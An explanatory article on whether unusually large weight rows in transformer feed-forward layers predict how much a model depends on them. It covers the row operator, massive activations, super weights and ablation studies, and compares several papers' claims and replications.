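# Do high-magnitude weight rows in transformer feed-forward layers predict causal importance?

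## Feed-forward rows, magnitude and causal importance

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. A feed-forward layer consists mainly of a few large matrices of weights, which are numbers learned in training. In many trained models, a handful of rows in these matrices produce outputs tens, hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those of a typical row in the same layer. Deleting one of these rows can ruin the model's predictions or have almost no effect, depending on the row.

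The magnitude of a feed-forward row can mean the size of its weights or the size of the outputs (activations) they produce on a test input. Its causal importance is how much the model's predictions worsen when the row is removed. In the preprint *Structure is not mechanism* (September 2026), Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares removed high-magnitude rows from 22 models, some trained on text and others on DNA, and compared the effect with that of removing other rows from the same layer. They concluded that magnitude picks out good candidates for important rows but doesn't measure how much each one matters.

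### The residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream, where every later layer can use it, unless one of them cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries, or coordinates, in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

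In trained transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. In theory no coordinate should be special, because each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through full matrices. One could rotate the stream, rotate the matrices to match, and obtain the same model with different coordinates. Anything large in the stream should therefore be spread thinly over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model of 200 million parameters. They ruled out the normalization step and the rounding of numbers, which left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main candidate, since it rescales the update of each weight individually. They did not claim to have proved that Adam is the cause. Whatever the cause, the outlying coordinates make it sensible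 to study the single row of weights that writes to one of them, which would otherwise be an arbitrary slice of the layer.

### The gated feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer of the original transformer had two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix with a pair of matrices whose outputs multiply each other:

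$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here x is the residual-stream vector at one token, after normalization, with d entries. The gate and up matrices each have m rows of length d, the down matrix has d rows of length m, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In SwiGLU, the most common version, σ is the SiLU function, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. The gate projection controls how much of the up projection passes through, and the down projection mixes the m products back into d coordinates. Where the gate values are large and positive, the result is roughly quadratic in x, so we can summarize the weights behind each output in a single matrix, the row operator.

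Shazeer measured a prediction loss of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the older design, with the number of weights and the amount of computation held equal. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Google's Gemma models have the same structure with a different σ.

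### Scalar weights, output rows and hidden channels

Claims that part of such a layer is critical can refer to parts of very different sizes. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has d = 4,096 and m = 14,336, so the three matrices of one layer hold about 176 million weights.

A scalar weight is one of these numbers, such as the entry in row k and column i of the down matrix. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing one particular scalar can raise a model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, defined below) by three orders of magnitude. They named such scalars super weights.

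An output row is a whole row of the down matrix, 14,336 weights in this model. Row k produces coordinate k of the layer's output:

$$y_k = \sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\;\sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of the gate and up matrices. Everything that the layer writes to coordinate k passes through this row. The rows that Tzanakakis and colleagues studied are output rows, and they call the outsized ones high-gain.

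A hidden channel is one of the m intermediate units. *Supernodes and Halos* (Cherilyn and Safaai, 2026) defines channel i as row i of the gate matrix, row i of the up matrix and column i of the down matrix, a total of 12,288 weights in Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the same unit as a neuron with two reading vectors and one output vector. When both reading vectors match something in the residual stream, the channel adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream, which can affect all d coordinates at once.

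Each scalar weight in the down matrix belongs to one output row and one hidden channel, so removing either one also removes the scalar. But if a model collapses without row k, the cause may be a single entry in that row or thousands of entries acting together. Distinguishing between these requires a finer intervention than removing the whole row.

Ablating output row k sets y_k to zero, which removes only one layer's feed-forward contribution to coordinate k of the residual stream. That coordinate still carries its component of the token's initial vector and whatever the other layers add. All 14,336 channels in that layer still compute and write to the other 4,095 coordinates.

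An experiment on attention layers indicates how much this can matter. Attention layers contain several units, called heads, whose results are mixed by an output matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared two ways of "zeroing a head" in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. One zeroes the head's own result before the mixing, and the other zeroes a head-sized slice of the layer's output after it. The two sets of importance scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. This is one small model, and heads are not feed-forward channels, but the algebra carries over because an output row is also a slice taken after the mixing. The damage from zeroing a row is evidence about what the layer writes to that coordinate, but it doesn't show which channels produced the value.

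### Measuring the damage

Ablation means removing or shrinking a component and measuring what changes. Tzanakakis and colleagues multiplied every entry of an output row by 1 − ε, with ε = 0.5 (halving) or ε = 1 (zeroing). Because y_k is a sum weighted by the row's entries, halving the row exactly halves what the layer writes to coordinate k at every token.

They then recomputed the native loss, i.e., the prediction loss that the model's original training minimized. For a decoder, a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next:

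$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

For encoders, which read the whole sequence at once, a similar loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens. The effect size is the relative change in loss, (L_ε − L_0) / L_0, where L_0 is the loss of the intact model. Some values are negative, meaning that the model predicts slightly better without the row.

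Many other papers report perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity grows exponentially with loss, the same damage looks much larger in perplexity. In GENERator, a decoder for DNA sequences, zeroing one row raised the loss by 37%, from 6.385 to 8.754, but raised perplexity nearly elevenfold, from about 593 to about 6,336. The percentage increase in loss also depends on the starting loss, since the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a lower loss. Adding 2.369 to a loss of 2.5 would be an increase of 95%. Percentages from different models should therefore be compared with care, and a percentage increase in loss should never be compared with a ratio of perplexities.

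Large values in the residual stream affect how to interpret an ablation. A massive activation is a residual-stream value orders of magnitude larger than the others, usually at a fixed coordinate and token position. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) apply the term roughly to values above 100 that are also about 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found values of around 2,000 against a median of 0.2.

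The favoured token position is often the first in the sequence, called BOS (beginning of sequence). Every later token in a decoder can attend to it, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this makes it a convenient place to store values that the model always needs.

Their interventions also show a weakness of zeroing. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B to zero at the layer where these first appear, perplexity on a standard text set rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set the same activations to their average value instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model depended on large values in those positions, but the values carried almost no information about the particular text. Huang notes that a value of exactly zero may never occur in training, so some of the measured damage can come from giving the model an unfamiliar value. Halving has the same problem to a lesser degree. A catastrophic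 result from zeroing therefore shows that the model depends on a component, but by itself is little evidence of what the component computes.

### Unusual, needed, and needed together

Tzanakakis and colleagues separate three questions: whether a component is unusual, whether the model depends on it, and how several components combine. To find out whether a row is unusual, it is enough to compare its weights, or its output on a test input, with those of the rest of the layer. Their main detector uses the activation ratio, which is a row's largest absolute output on a test input divided by the median of that quantity over all rows in the layer. It accepts a row as a candidate when the ratio is 5 or more. Testing whether the model depends on the row requires intervening on it. Testing how rows combine requires intervening on several at once, because two rows that can each compensate for the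 other's removal will both look dispensable when removed one at a time.

A measure of how unusual a component is can predict its importance in a weak or a strong sense. The weak sense is enrichment, which means that flagged components are important more often than unflagged ones. The strong sense is calibration, which means that the size of the score predicts the size of the effect. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose we take ten rows from one layer, flag those with an activation ratio of at least 5, and zero each row in turn.

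| Row | Activation ratio | Flagged | Rise in loss when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | yes | 20% |
| 2 | 300 | yes | 150% |
| 3 | 40 | yes | 4% |
| 4 | 8 | yes | 90% |
| 5 | 1.9 | no | 0.03% |
| 6 | 1.6 | no | 0.01% |
| 7 | 1.3 | no | 0.05% |
| 8 | 1.0 | no | 0.00% |
| 9 | 0.8 | no | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.6 | no | 0.02% |

If a row counts as important when zeroing it raises the loss by at least 10%, three of the four flagged rows are important and none of the other six are. The flagged rows are therefore strongly enriched for important ones and a good place to start looking for them. But the size of a row's ratio does not predict how much zeroing it raises the loss. Row 1 has a ratio 250 times that of row 4, yet zeroing it raises the loss less than a quarter as much.

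A correlation over all ten rows would hide this. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.73 here, which many readers would take as good evidence that a higher ratio means more damage. But it is exactly 0 among the flagged rows and 0.03 among the unflagged rows, so the 0.73 comes entirely from the gap between the two groups. A score can also fall in between, ranking the rows correctly by damage without indicating the amounts.

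The pattern in the table can occur in a trained model. In one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open text model, Tzanakakis and colleagues found that removing a row with an activation ratio of 358.6 raised the loss by 2.2%, while removing another with a ratio of 63.5 raised it by 287.2%.

The practical value of magnitude depends on which of these properties it has. In interpretability research, which tries to work out how trained networks compute, a calibrated score would let a researcher identify a model's critical parts from its weights or a single test run, whereas enrichment only shortens the list of parts worth testing by experiment. Pruning deletes parts of a model to make it smaller, and a poor score can remove parts the model needs. When Cherilyn and Safaai removed half of the hidden channels in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 6.2 to 989.2 with a method that scores weights by their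 size times the size of their inputs, and to 54.8 with one that protects the channels to which the loss is most sensitive. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and a few very large values widen the range that those bits must cover. Some methods, such as LLM.int8(), keep the outlying dimensions at higher precision, which uses more memory, so engineers would like to know which large values the model needs.

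## What the weights alone can and cannot show

Finding the rows a model needs would take the least compute if they could be identified from the stored weights alone, without running the model on any text. What an output row writes depends on the gate and up matrices that feed it as well as on its own entries, so Tzanakakis and colleagues combine all three sets of weights into one matrix per row. They then measure how large this matrix is and how concentrated it is in a single direction.

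### The row operator

Let d_ki stand for W_down[k,i], and d_k for the whole of row k. (A plain d is still the width of the residual stream.) Suppose that the gate function σ did nothing, so that σ(z) = z. Hidden channel i would then add d_ki (g_i · x)(u_i · x) to coordinate k. This equals d_ki xᵀ(g_i u_iᵀ)x, where g_i u_iᵀ is a d × d matrix holding every product of an entry of g_i with an entry of u_i. Summing over the channels gives

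$$y_k = x^\top U_k\, x, \qquad U_k = \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

The matrix U_k is the row operator. Its entry in row a and column b measures how strongly the product of input coordinates a and b drives output coordinate k.

Some networks leave out σ, so a row's output is exactly xᵀU_k x. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained small image classifiers with these bilinear layers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. For each handwritten digit, they formed the corresponding matrix and split it into eigenvectors, which are input patterns, each with a strength. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, so in these classifiers the weights alone were enough to describe compactly what the layer computes.

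They also point out that such a matrix contains redundant information. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part A, with Aᵀ = −A, and xᵀAx is zero for every x. For instance, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) gives x₁x₂ − x₂x₁ = 0. A bilinear row whose U_k is antisymmetric would therefore never write anything, however large U_k is.

SwiGLU layers are different, because SiLU(z) = z · a(z) with a(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a number between 0 and 1. The output of a row is then

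$$y_k = x^\top \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(g_i \cdot x)\, d_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top\Big)\, x$$

The matrix in brackets changes with every input, and U_k is what it would be if all the gates were fully open. U_k therefore describes the weights behind the row, but xᵀU_k x is not what the row computes.

Two rows can even share the same U_k and behave differently. For example, a channel with d_ki = 1, g_i · x = 5 and u_i · x = 2 contributes SiLU(5) × 2 ≈ 9.93. Reversing the signs of both g_i and u_i leaves g_i u_iᵀ unchanged, but the contribution drops to SiLU(−5) × (−2) ≈ 0.07. The two contributions add up to exactly 10, this channel's value of xᵀU_k x. Likewise, for a whole row, xᵀU_k x equals the row's output on x plus its output on −x, and U_k doesn't determine how that total divides between them.

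The approximation is nevertheless good for a small set of tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) derived the same U_k for Llama 2 7B in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* and ran the model on 1,024 sentences. They found that SiLU barely changed the direction or length of the vector of gate values at tokens with massive activations, in the layers that create or remove these activations. U_k is therefore most accurate at the tokens with the most extreme outputs, but it may be inaccurate at ordinary tokens.

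### Size and concentration

The operator norm ‖U_k‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of U_k, also known as the Frobenius norm. (Mathematicians usually reserve "operator norm" for the largest singular value.) Building U_k for all 4,096 rows of one layer in Llama-3.1-8B would mean storing about 69 billion numbers. Expanding the square avoids this:

$$\|U_k\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} d_{ki}\, d_{kj}\, (g_i \cdot g_j)(u_i \cdot u_j) = d_k^\top K\, d_k, \qquad K_{ij} = (g_i \cdot g_j)(u_i \cdot u_j)$$

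K depends only on the gate and up matrices, so one computation of K serves every row in the layer.

The terms with i = j are the squared sizes of the single channels' contributions, d_ki² ‖g_i‖² ‖u_i‖². A tempting shortcut, the diagonal approximation, keeps these and drops the cross terms between different channels. Consider a row with two channels and an input with two coordinates:

- d = (1, 1)
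- g₁ = g₂ = (1, 0)
- u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (−0.9, 0)

Here K₁₁ = 1, K₂₂ = 0.81 and K₁₂ = K₂₁ = −0.9. The exact squared norm is 1 + 0.81 − 1.8 = 0.01, so the norm is 0.1. The diagonal approximation gives √1.81 ≈ 1.35, more than 13 times the exact norm. Because the two channels open together and nearly cancel, the row writes only a tenth of what the first channel would write alone. If u₂ were (0.9, 0), the channels would reinforce each other and the exact norm would be 1.9, while the approximation would stay at 1.35.

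With thousands of channels, the error can be far greater. A row made of n identical channels has n times the norm of one channel, but the diagonal approximation gives only √n times. If all 14,336 channels of a Llama-3.1-8B layer were identical, the approximation would underestimate the norm by a factor of about 120.

Tzanakakis and colleagues consider the cross terms too large to ignore, particularly in DNA models, and used the approximation for only one check. In Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B, where Yu and colleagues had already located super weights, the approximation ranked the row containing the super weight first in its layer. It can evidently find a row that is extreme enough, but it is too crude for comparing models.

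The exact norm also does not capture some effects of the gate. Reversing the signs of g₂ and u₂ in the original example gives g₂ = (−1, 0) and u₂ = (0.9, 0). This leaves U_k unchanged, with a norm of 0.1. But the two channels now open on opposite inputs and no longer cancel, so at x = (5, 0) the row's output rises from about 2.5 to about 24.7.

To measure concentration, one splits U_k into its singular directions. Each direction is a matrix of the simplest kind, the product of one column and one row, and has a strength τ_j, called a singular value. The squares of these strengths add up to ‖U_k‖². Spectral concentration is the share that belongs to the strongest:

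$$q_1 = \frac{\tau_1^2}{\sum_j \tau_j^2}$$

If q1 is 1, the operator reduces to a single pair of reading directions. If ten directions have equal strength, q1 is 0.1. A row in which one hidden channel dominates must have a q1 close to 1, because each channel contributes a matrix whose own q1 is 1. But in the two-channel example q1 is exactly 1 even though both channels matter, so a high q1 is not evidence that a single channel, let alone a single scalar, is responsible for the row's output.

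### Why not use the row's own norm?

The length of the row itself, ‖d_k‖, is a simpler measure than U_k, but we can change it at will by rescaling weights, without changing what the model computes. If we multiply u_i by a constant c and divide column i of the down matrix by c, the channel's value grows by a factor of c and every weight applied to it shrinks by the same factor, so the layer's output is the same for every input. U_k also stays the same, because it depends on d_ki and u_i only through their product.

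In the two-channel row, setting c = 0.01 for the first channel changes d = (1, 1) to d = (100, 1). This increases the row's length from about 1.4 to about 100 without changing any prediction. ‖d_k‖ may still carry information because training settles on a particular scaling, but the network's function does not depend on that scaling. The same applies to the size of a single entry in the down matrix.

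U_k removes this ambiguity, but others remain. Normalization layers usually multiply each coordinate of x by a learned scale, and moving that scale into the gate and up matrices changes U_k but not the model's output. Norms are therefore comparable only if every U_k includes the scale. Conversely, multiplying gate row g_i by c and dividing column i of the down matrix by c changes the function, because SiLU is not linear, but leaves U_k the same.

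### High-gain rows in 23 models

Tzanakakis and colleagues used these measures to compare high-gain rows across 23 models. They chose the rows by their outputs on a single test input, mostly using the activation ratio, rather than by weight. An additional DNA model, Evo2-7B, contributed no row because its highest ratio was 2.22, below the threshold of 5. In all 20 models where they could repeat the measurement on 24 more inputs, the chosen row had the largest output in its layer every time.

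The rows vary in shape, with q1 ranging from 0.389 in NTv3, a DNA encoder, to 0.9996 in EuroBERT-610M, a text encoder. Model size and whether a model is an encoder or a decoder together explained only about 16% of the variation, and values for text and DNA models overlapped widely. The low end of the range depends partly on how one picks the row. In DNABERT-2, another DNA encoder, the row with the largest absolute output has a q1 of 0.793, while the row with the largest activation ratio has a q1 of 0.379, lower than any value in the survey.

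The authors then compared the chosen row with others from its layer in 22 of the models, leaving out Phi-3-mini, for which they had fixed six rows instead of one. In every model, the chosen row was more concentrated than each of five random rows, and the median gap between its q1 and their average q1 was 0.935.

But the random rows had only 3–8% of the chosen row's norm, so this comparison cannot separate concentration from size. The gap nearly vanished against the five other rows with the highest norms in the layer. The chosen row's q1 exceeded that of the most concentrated of these five by a median of only 0.014, and in 7 of the 22 models at least one of the five was more concentrated. This is plausibly because a few strong channels reading similar directions raise both the norm and q1. Whatever the reason, knowing q1 as well as the norm helps little in singling out a row.

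The norm itself did better. In 21 of the 22 models, the row chosen for its extreme output also had the highest operator norm in its layer. The exception was GENERator-PROK-1.2B, a DNA decoder, in which two other rows had higher norms. Someone who knew which layer to examine could have found nearly all of these rows without running the models. Sun and colleagues found a similar match in Llama 2 7B, where the coordinates with massive activations are exactly those whose U_k has an exceptionally large norm. They found such norms only in the few layers that create or remove the activations.

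### From a large norm to a large effect

The weights can show which rows are capable of extreme outputs, but not how much the loss depends on them. In a bilinear layer, the output of a row can't exceed ‖U_k‖ ‖x‖², and it reaches that limit only if the input points in the right direction. Sun and colleagues found that a single eigenvalue λ dominates in the rows behind the massive activations in Llama 2 7B, so the output is roughly λ times the squared projection of x onto one trigger direction. Normalization gives x a squared length of d, here 4,096, so an input along the trigger direction produces an output of 4,096λ, whereas an input in a random direction produces λ on average. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary set off massive activations when placed first in the text, but these tokens rarely did so in later positions. If real inputs never pointed in the trigger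 direction, the row would have no effect, even though its norm would be just as large.

A channel with large weights contributes almost nothing while its gate is closed. Even when its output is large, removing the row may have little effect. Later layers may have near-zero weights on coordinate k, or one of them may cancel the output by writing the opposite value. Another component may also supply the same information once the row is gone. None of this can be read from U_k, which contains weights from only one layer.

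A standard approximation makes the missing factors explicit. Let γ_k be the derivative of the loss with respect to y_k at a given token, and h_k the second derivative. Zeroing the row changes y_k by −y_k, so to second order the average change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[y_k \gamma_k] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[y_k^2\, h_k] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[y_k^2\, \gamma_k^2]$$

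where the average runs over tokens of real text. The first term measures how the loss responds when the entire row shrinks slightly. At a minimum of the training loss it is zero, because otherwise a small change to the row would improve the model. The last step replaces the curvature h_k with the squared gradient, known as the Fisher approximation, as Cherilyn and Safaai do in their score for hidden channels.

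The norm of U_k provides information only about y_k, which also depends on the inputs. It does not measure γ_k, which depends on everything downstream of the row, or indicate whether y_k and γ_k are large at the same tokens. Suppose y_k is 2 at one token and 0 at another. If γ_k is 0 at the first token and 1 at the second, the estimated damage is 0. If the γ_k values are swapped, the estimated damage is 1, even though the values of y_k and the average of γ_k are unchanged.

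This estimate treats tokens separately, although zeroing a row affects all of them at once. It also assumes a small change, so it is least reliable for high-magnitude rows, where zeroing can remove an output a thousand times larger than its neighbours. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what a norm leaves out than for predicting the damage from zeroing the row.

### Interference weights

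Turner, Wu and Batson measured how well size predicts effect across many weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 coordinates and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its feed-forward layer has no gate. They approximated that layer with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, then multiplied out the model's matrices to get the direct effect of each token, position or feature on every other unit it feeds. These products are called virtual weights, and there are about 331 million of them.

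Thousands of tokens and features share only 256 coordinates, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. As a result, some pairs have a sizeable virtual weight that serves no purpose. A virtual weight counts as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse.

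They scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. Effectiveness is a second-order estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that feeds output token j, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. Size enters through w², but the other factor depends entirely on the data. It is close to zero if token j is never plausible when the source is active, as with "IN" and "utions".

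Differences in effectiveness came mostly from the data factor. Among the weights from "IN" to the output, the median weight was about a third as large as the largest, which would account for a ninefold difference in effectiveness, but the actual difference between the median and maximum effectiveness was about 10,000-fold. Size was only weakly related to helpfulness, and across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. One exception was a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights were on the byte sequences that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful.

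Effectiveness was also a better guide than size to which weights could be pruned. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by about 0.01, from a baseline of 3.38. Removing the same number by size did more damage, as it did at every level of pruning when the model was pruned as a whole. Effectiveness was still an imperfect guide, since helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in its middle range. The weights were all helpful only at the very top, in a sample of 1,111 weights.

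This is strong evidence that ordinary differences in size barely predict the effect on the loss, but weaker evidence about rows and scalars far outside the normal range. The virtual weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve, with no value close to a thousand times the median. They are also products of several matrices, so removing one does not correspond to deleting any stored parameter. Experiments on larger models are needed to test whether a single stored weight can be so extreme that its size does show it is important.

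## Reports of single weights that break a model

Researchers became interested in critical rows while searching for the source of massive activations. In the models that Yu and colleagues examined, a massive activation first appeared right after one feed-forward layer, then kept the same coordinate and size through the later layers. They traced it to a single multiplication inside that feed-forward layer.

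### Finding a super weight

Write h_i for the value of hidden channel i as it enters the down-projection. If one weight in output row k is far larger than most and multiplies a hidden value that is also far larger than most, their product dominates the row's output:

$$y_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{\text{down}}[k,j]\,h_j \;\approx\; W_{\text{down}}[k,i]\,h_i$$

The search needs one prompt and one forward pass (a single run of the model, without training). In each layer, one records the largest value entering the down-projection and the largest value leaving it. A layer where both spike is a candidate. The input spike's position gives the hidden channel i, and the output spike's position gives the output row k. One then zeroes the weight at [k, i] and repeats the search until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

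In Llama-7B, both spikes occur in layer 2 (counting from 0), at hidden channel 7003 and output row 3968. Zeroing that one weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so it is the main source but not the only one. The search found 21 super weights in nine models:

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Output rows | Hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
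| Llama-30B | 3 | 3, 3, 10 | 5633 | 12817, 17439, 14386 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808, 2723 |

In four of the five models with several super weights, a model's super weights all write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, even when they are in different layers. In the fifth, Phi-3-mini, channel 808 in layer 2 and channel 2723 in layer 4 each write to the same three coordinates. An output row therefore seems the natural unit to study in most of these models, but in Phi-3-mini a hidden channel would fit at least as well.

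The fourth super weight that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32, although they write that super weights are always in an early layer. They also found that two models fine-tuned to follow instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat, have their super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

### Removing it

Yu and colleagues then compared two versions of Llama-7B, one with only the super weight zeroed and one with the super weight kept but the 7,000 largest other weights zeroed. Zeroing the super weight raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.67 to 1,211, while zeroing the 7,000 others raised it only to 6.08. Average accuracy on seven standard tests, where guessing would give about 30%, fell from 70.1% to 35.1% without the super weight and to 69.2% without the others. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word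 of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5% without the super weight.

"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" reports that removing a single weight from Llama-7B increased perplexity about 214-fold on WikiText-2 and 108-fold on C4, a collection of web text. These increases are closer to two orders of magnitude than the three the paper describes.

Removing the super weight from Llama-7B raises the probability of common words. Over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while that of a full stop rose 5-fold and that of a comma 10-fold. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, whereas the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress the probability of common words. This fits the change in output, but suppression may not be the weight's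 function. Many other kinds of damage might have the same effect, because a model that has lost most of its information about the context could do little better than predict frequent words.

"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" tests whether the super weight acts only through the massive activation by zeroing the weight and restoring the activation at the layer where it first appears. Restoring the activation raised average accuracy to about 50%, recovering 42% of the accuracy lost by zeroing the weight. The weight must therefore also matter through its effect on the output at other tokens.

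Making a super weight larger had little effect on accuracy. Multiplying it by the factor, up to 3, that gave the best average accuracy raised that average from 70.1% to 70.5% in Llama-7B and by 0.1 points or less in three other models. Even these gains may be partly luck, because the factor was chosen on the same tests used to report them. The weight must be large for Llama-7B to work, but its exact size seems to matter little.

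### Are super weights the largest weights?

The search selects weights by activations, so a super weight doesn't have to be the largest number in its matrix. Yu and colleagues state that the 7,000 weights they zeroed in Llama-7B included some larger than the super weight. Apple's summary of the paper repeats this, but it isn't independent confirmation because four of the five authors worked there. The claim is well supported for Llama-7B. The published list gives the positions of super weights but not their values, so checking the claim for the other models requires looking up the listed entries in the public weights.

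A small weight can contribute more than a large one because a weight's contribution is its product with a hidden value. A weight of 0.5 on a channel that reaches 1,000 contributes 500, while a weight of 2 on a channel that stays near 0.1 contributes about 0.2. The stored size is also partly arbitrary, since rescaling the channel's up row and down column can shrink a super weight without changing the model's predictions.

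A weight's size still helps narrow the search for a super weight. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, and Yu and colleagues describe its super weight as one of the large outliers. If it is among the 7,001 largest, a random pick from those would be nearly a million times more likely to find it than a random pick from the whole model, but would still be wrong 7,000 times out of 7,001. Size therefore has almost no practical value for identifying the weight. It also doesn't show how much a weight matters, since some larger weights barely matter. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) scores each weight by its size and gradient together, which adds some of the information about the loss that size lacks.

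### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test on ten models. In five they zeroed weights at coordinates they attribute to Yu and colleagues. In the other five, for which they had no such coordinates, they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections. The last column below gives their perplexities converted to losses.

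| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Published coordinates* | | | | |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | +319% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | +371% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | +263% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | – |
| *Largest weights* | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 8.92 | 8.92 | 0% |
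| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 11.96 | 11.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 | −0.05% |

The first half of the table strongly confirms that removing a few weights can break a model. A separate group at another company zeroed between one and six weights, and every model collapsed. The second half shows that removing the largest weights can be harmless. In each of the five models, removing the top-ranked weights had no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.20) even exceed those in OLMo-1B (0.83), but this is weaker evidence because raw weights in different models have no common scale.

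No model appears in both halves of the table. The five models that survived weight removal may contain super weights that a ranking by size missed, or they may contain none for any method to find. Searching for activation spikes in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or zeroing the largest harmless-looking weights in OLMo-1B, would help distinguish these explanations. Subramanian and colleagues say in their abstract that the damage from removing super weights does not extend to all language models. Their data support only the narrower conclusion in their appendix, that ranking by size doesn't find such weights in every model. Yu and colleagues' comparison within Llama-7B is better evidence against size as a predictor of importance, because it holds the model fixed.

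Subramanian and colleagues also describe their methods inconsistently. They give the number of models as six, nine and ten in different places, though the full table has ten. They write in one passage that they chose the OLMo weights by size, and in others that they used the published coordinates. The difference matters because choosing by size would then have worked in two models. The table and the discussion of limitations both suggest that they used the published coordinates. The source of the three coordinates in Llama-3-8B is unclear, since neither the 2024 list nor Apple's summary includes that model.

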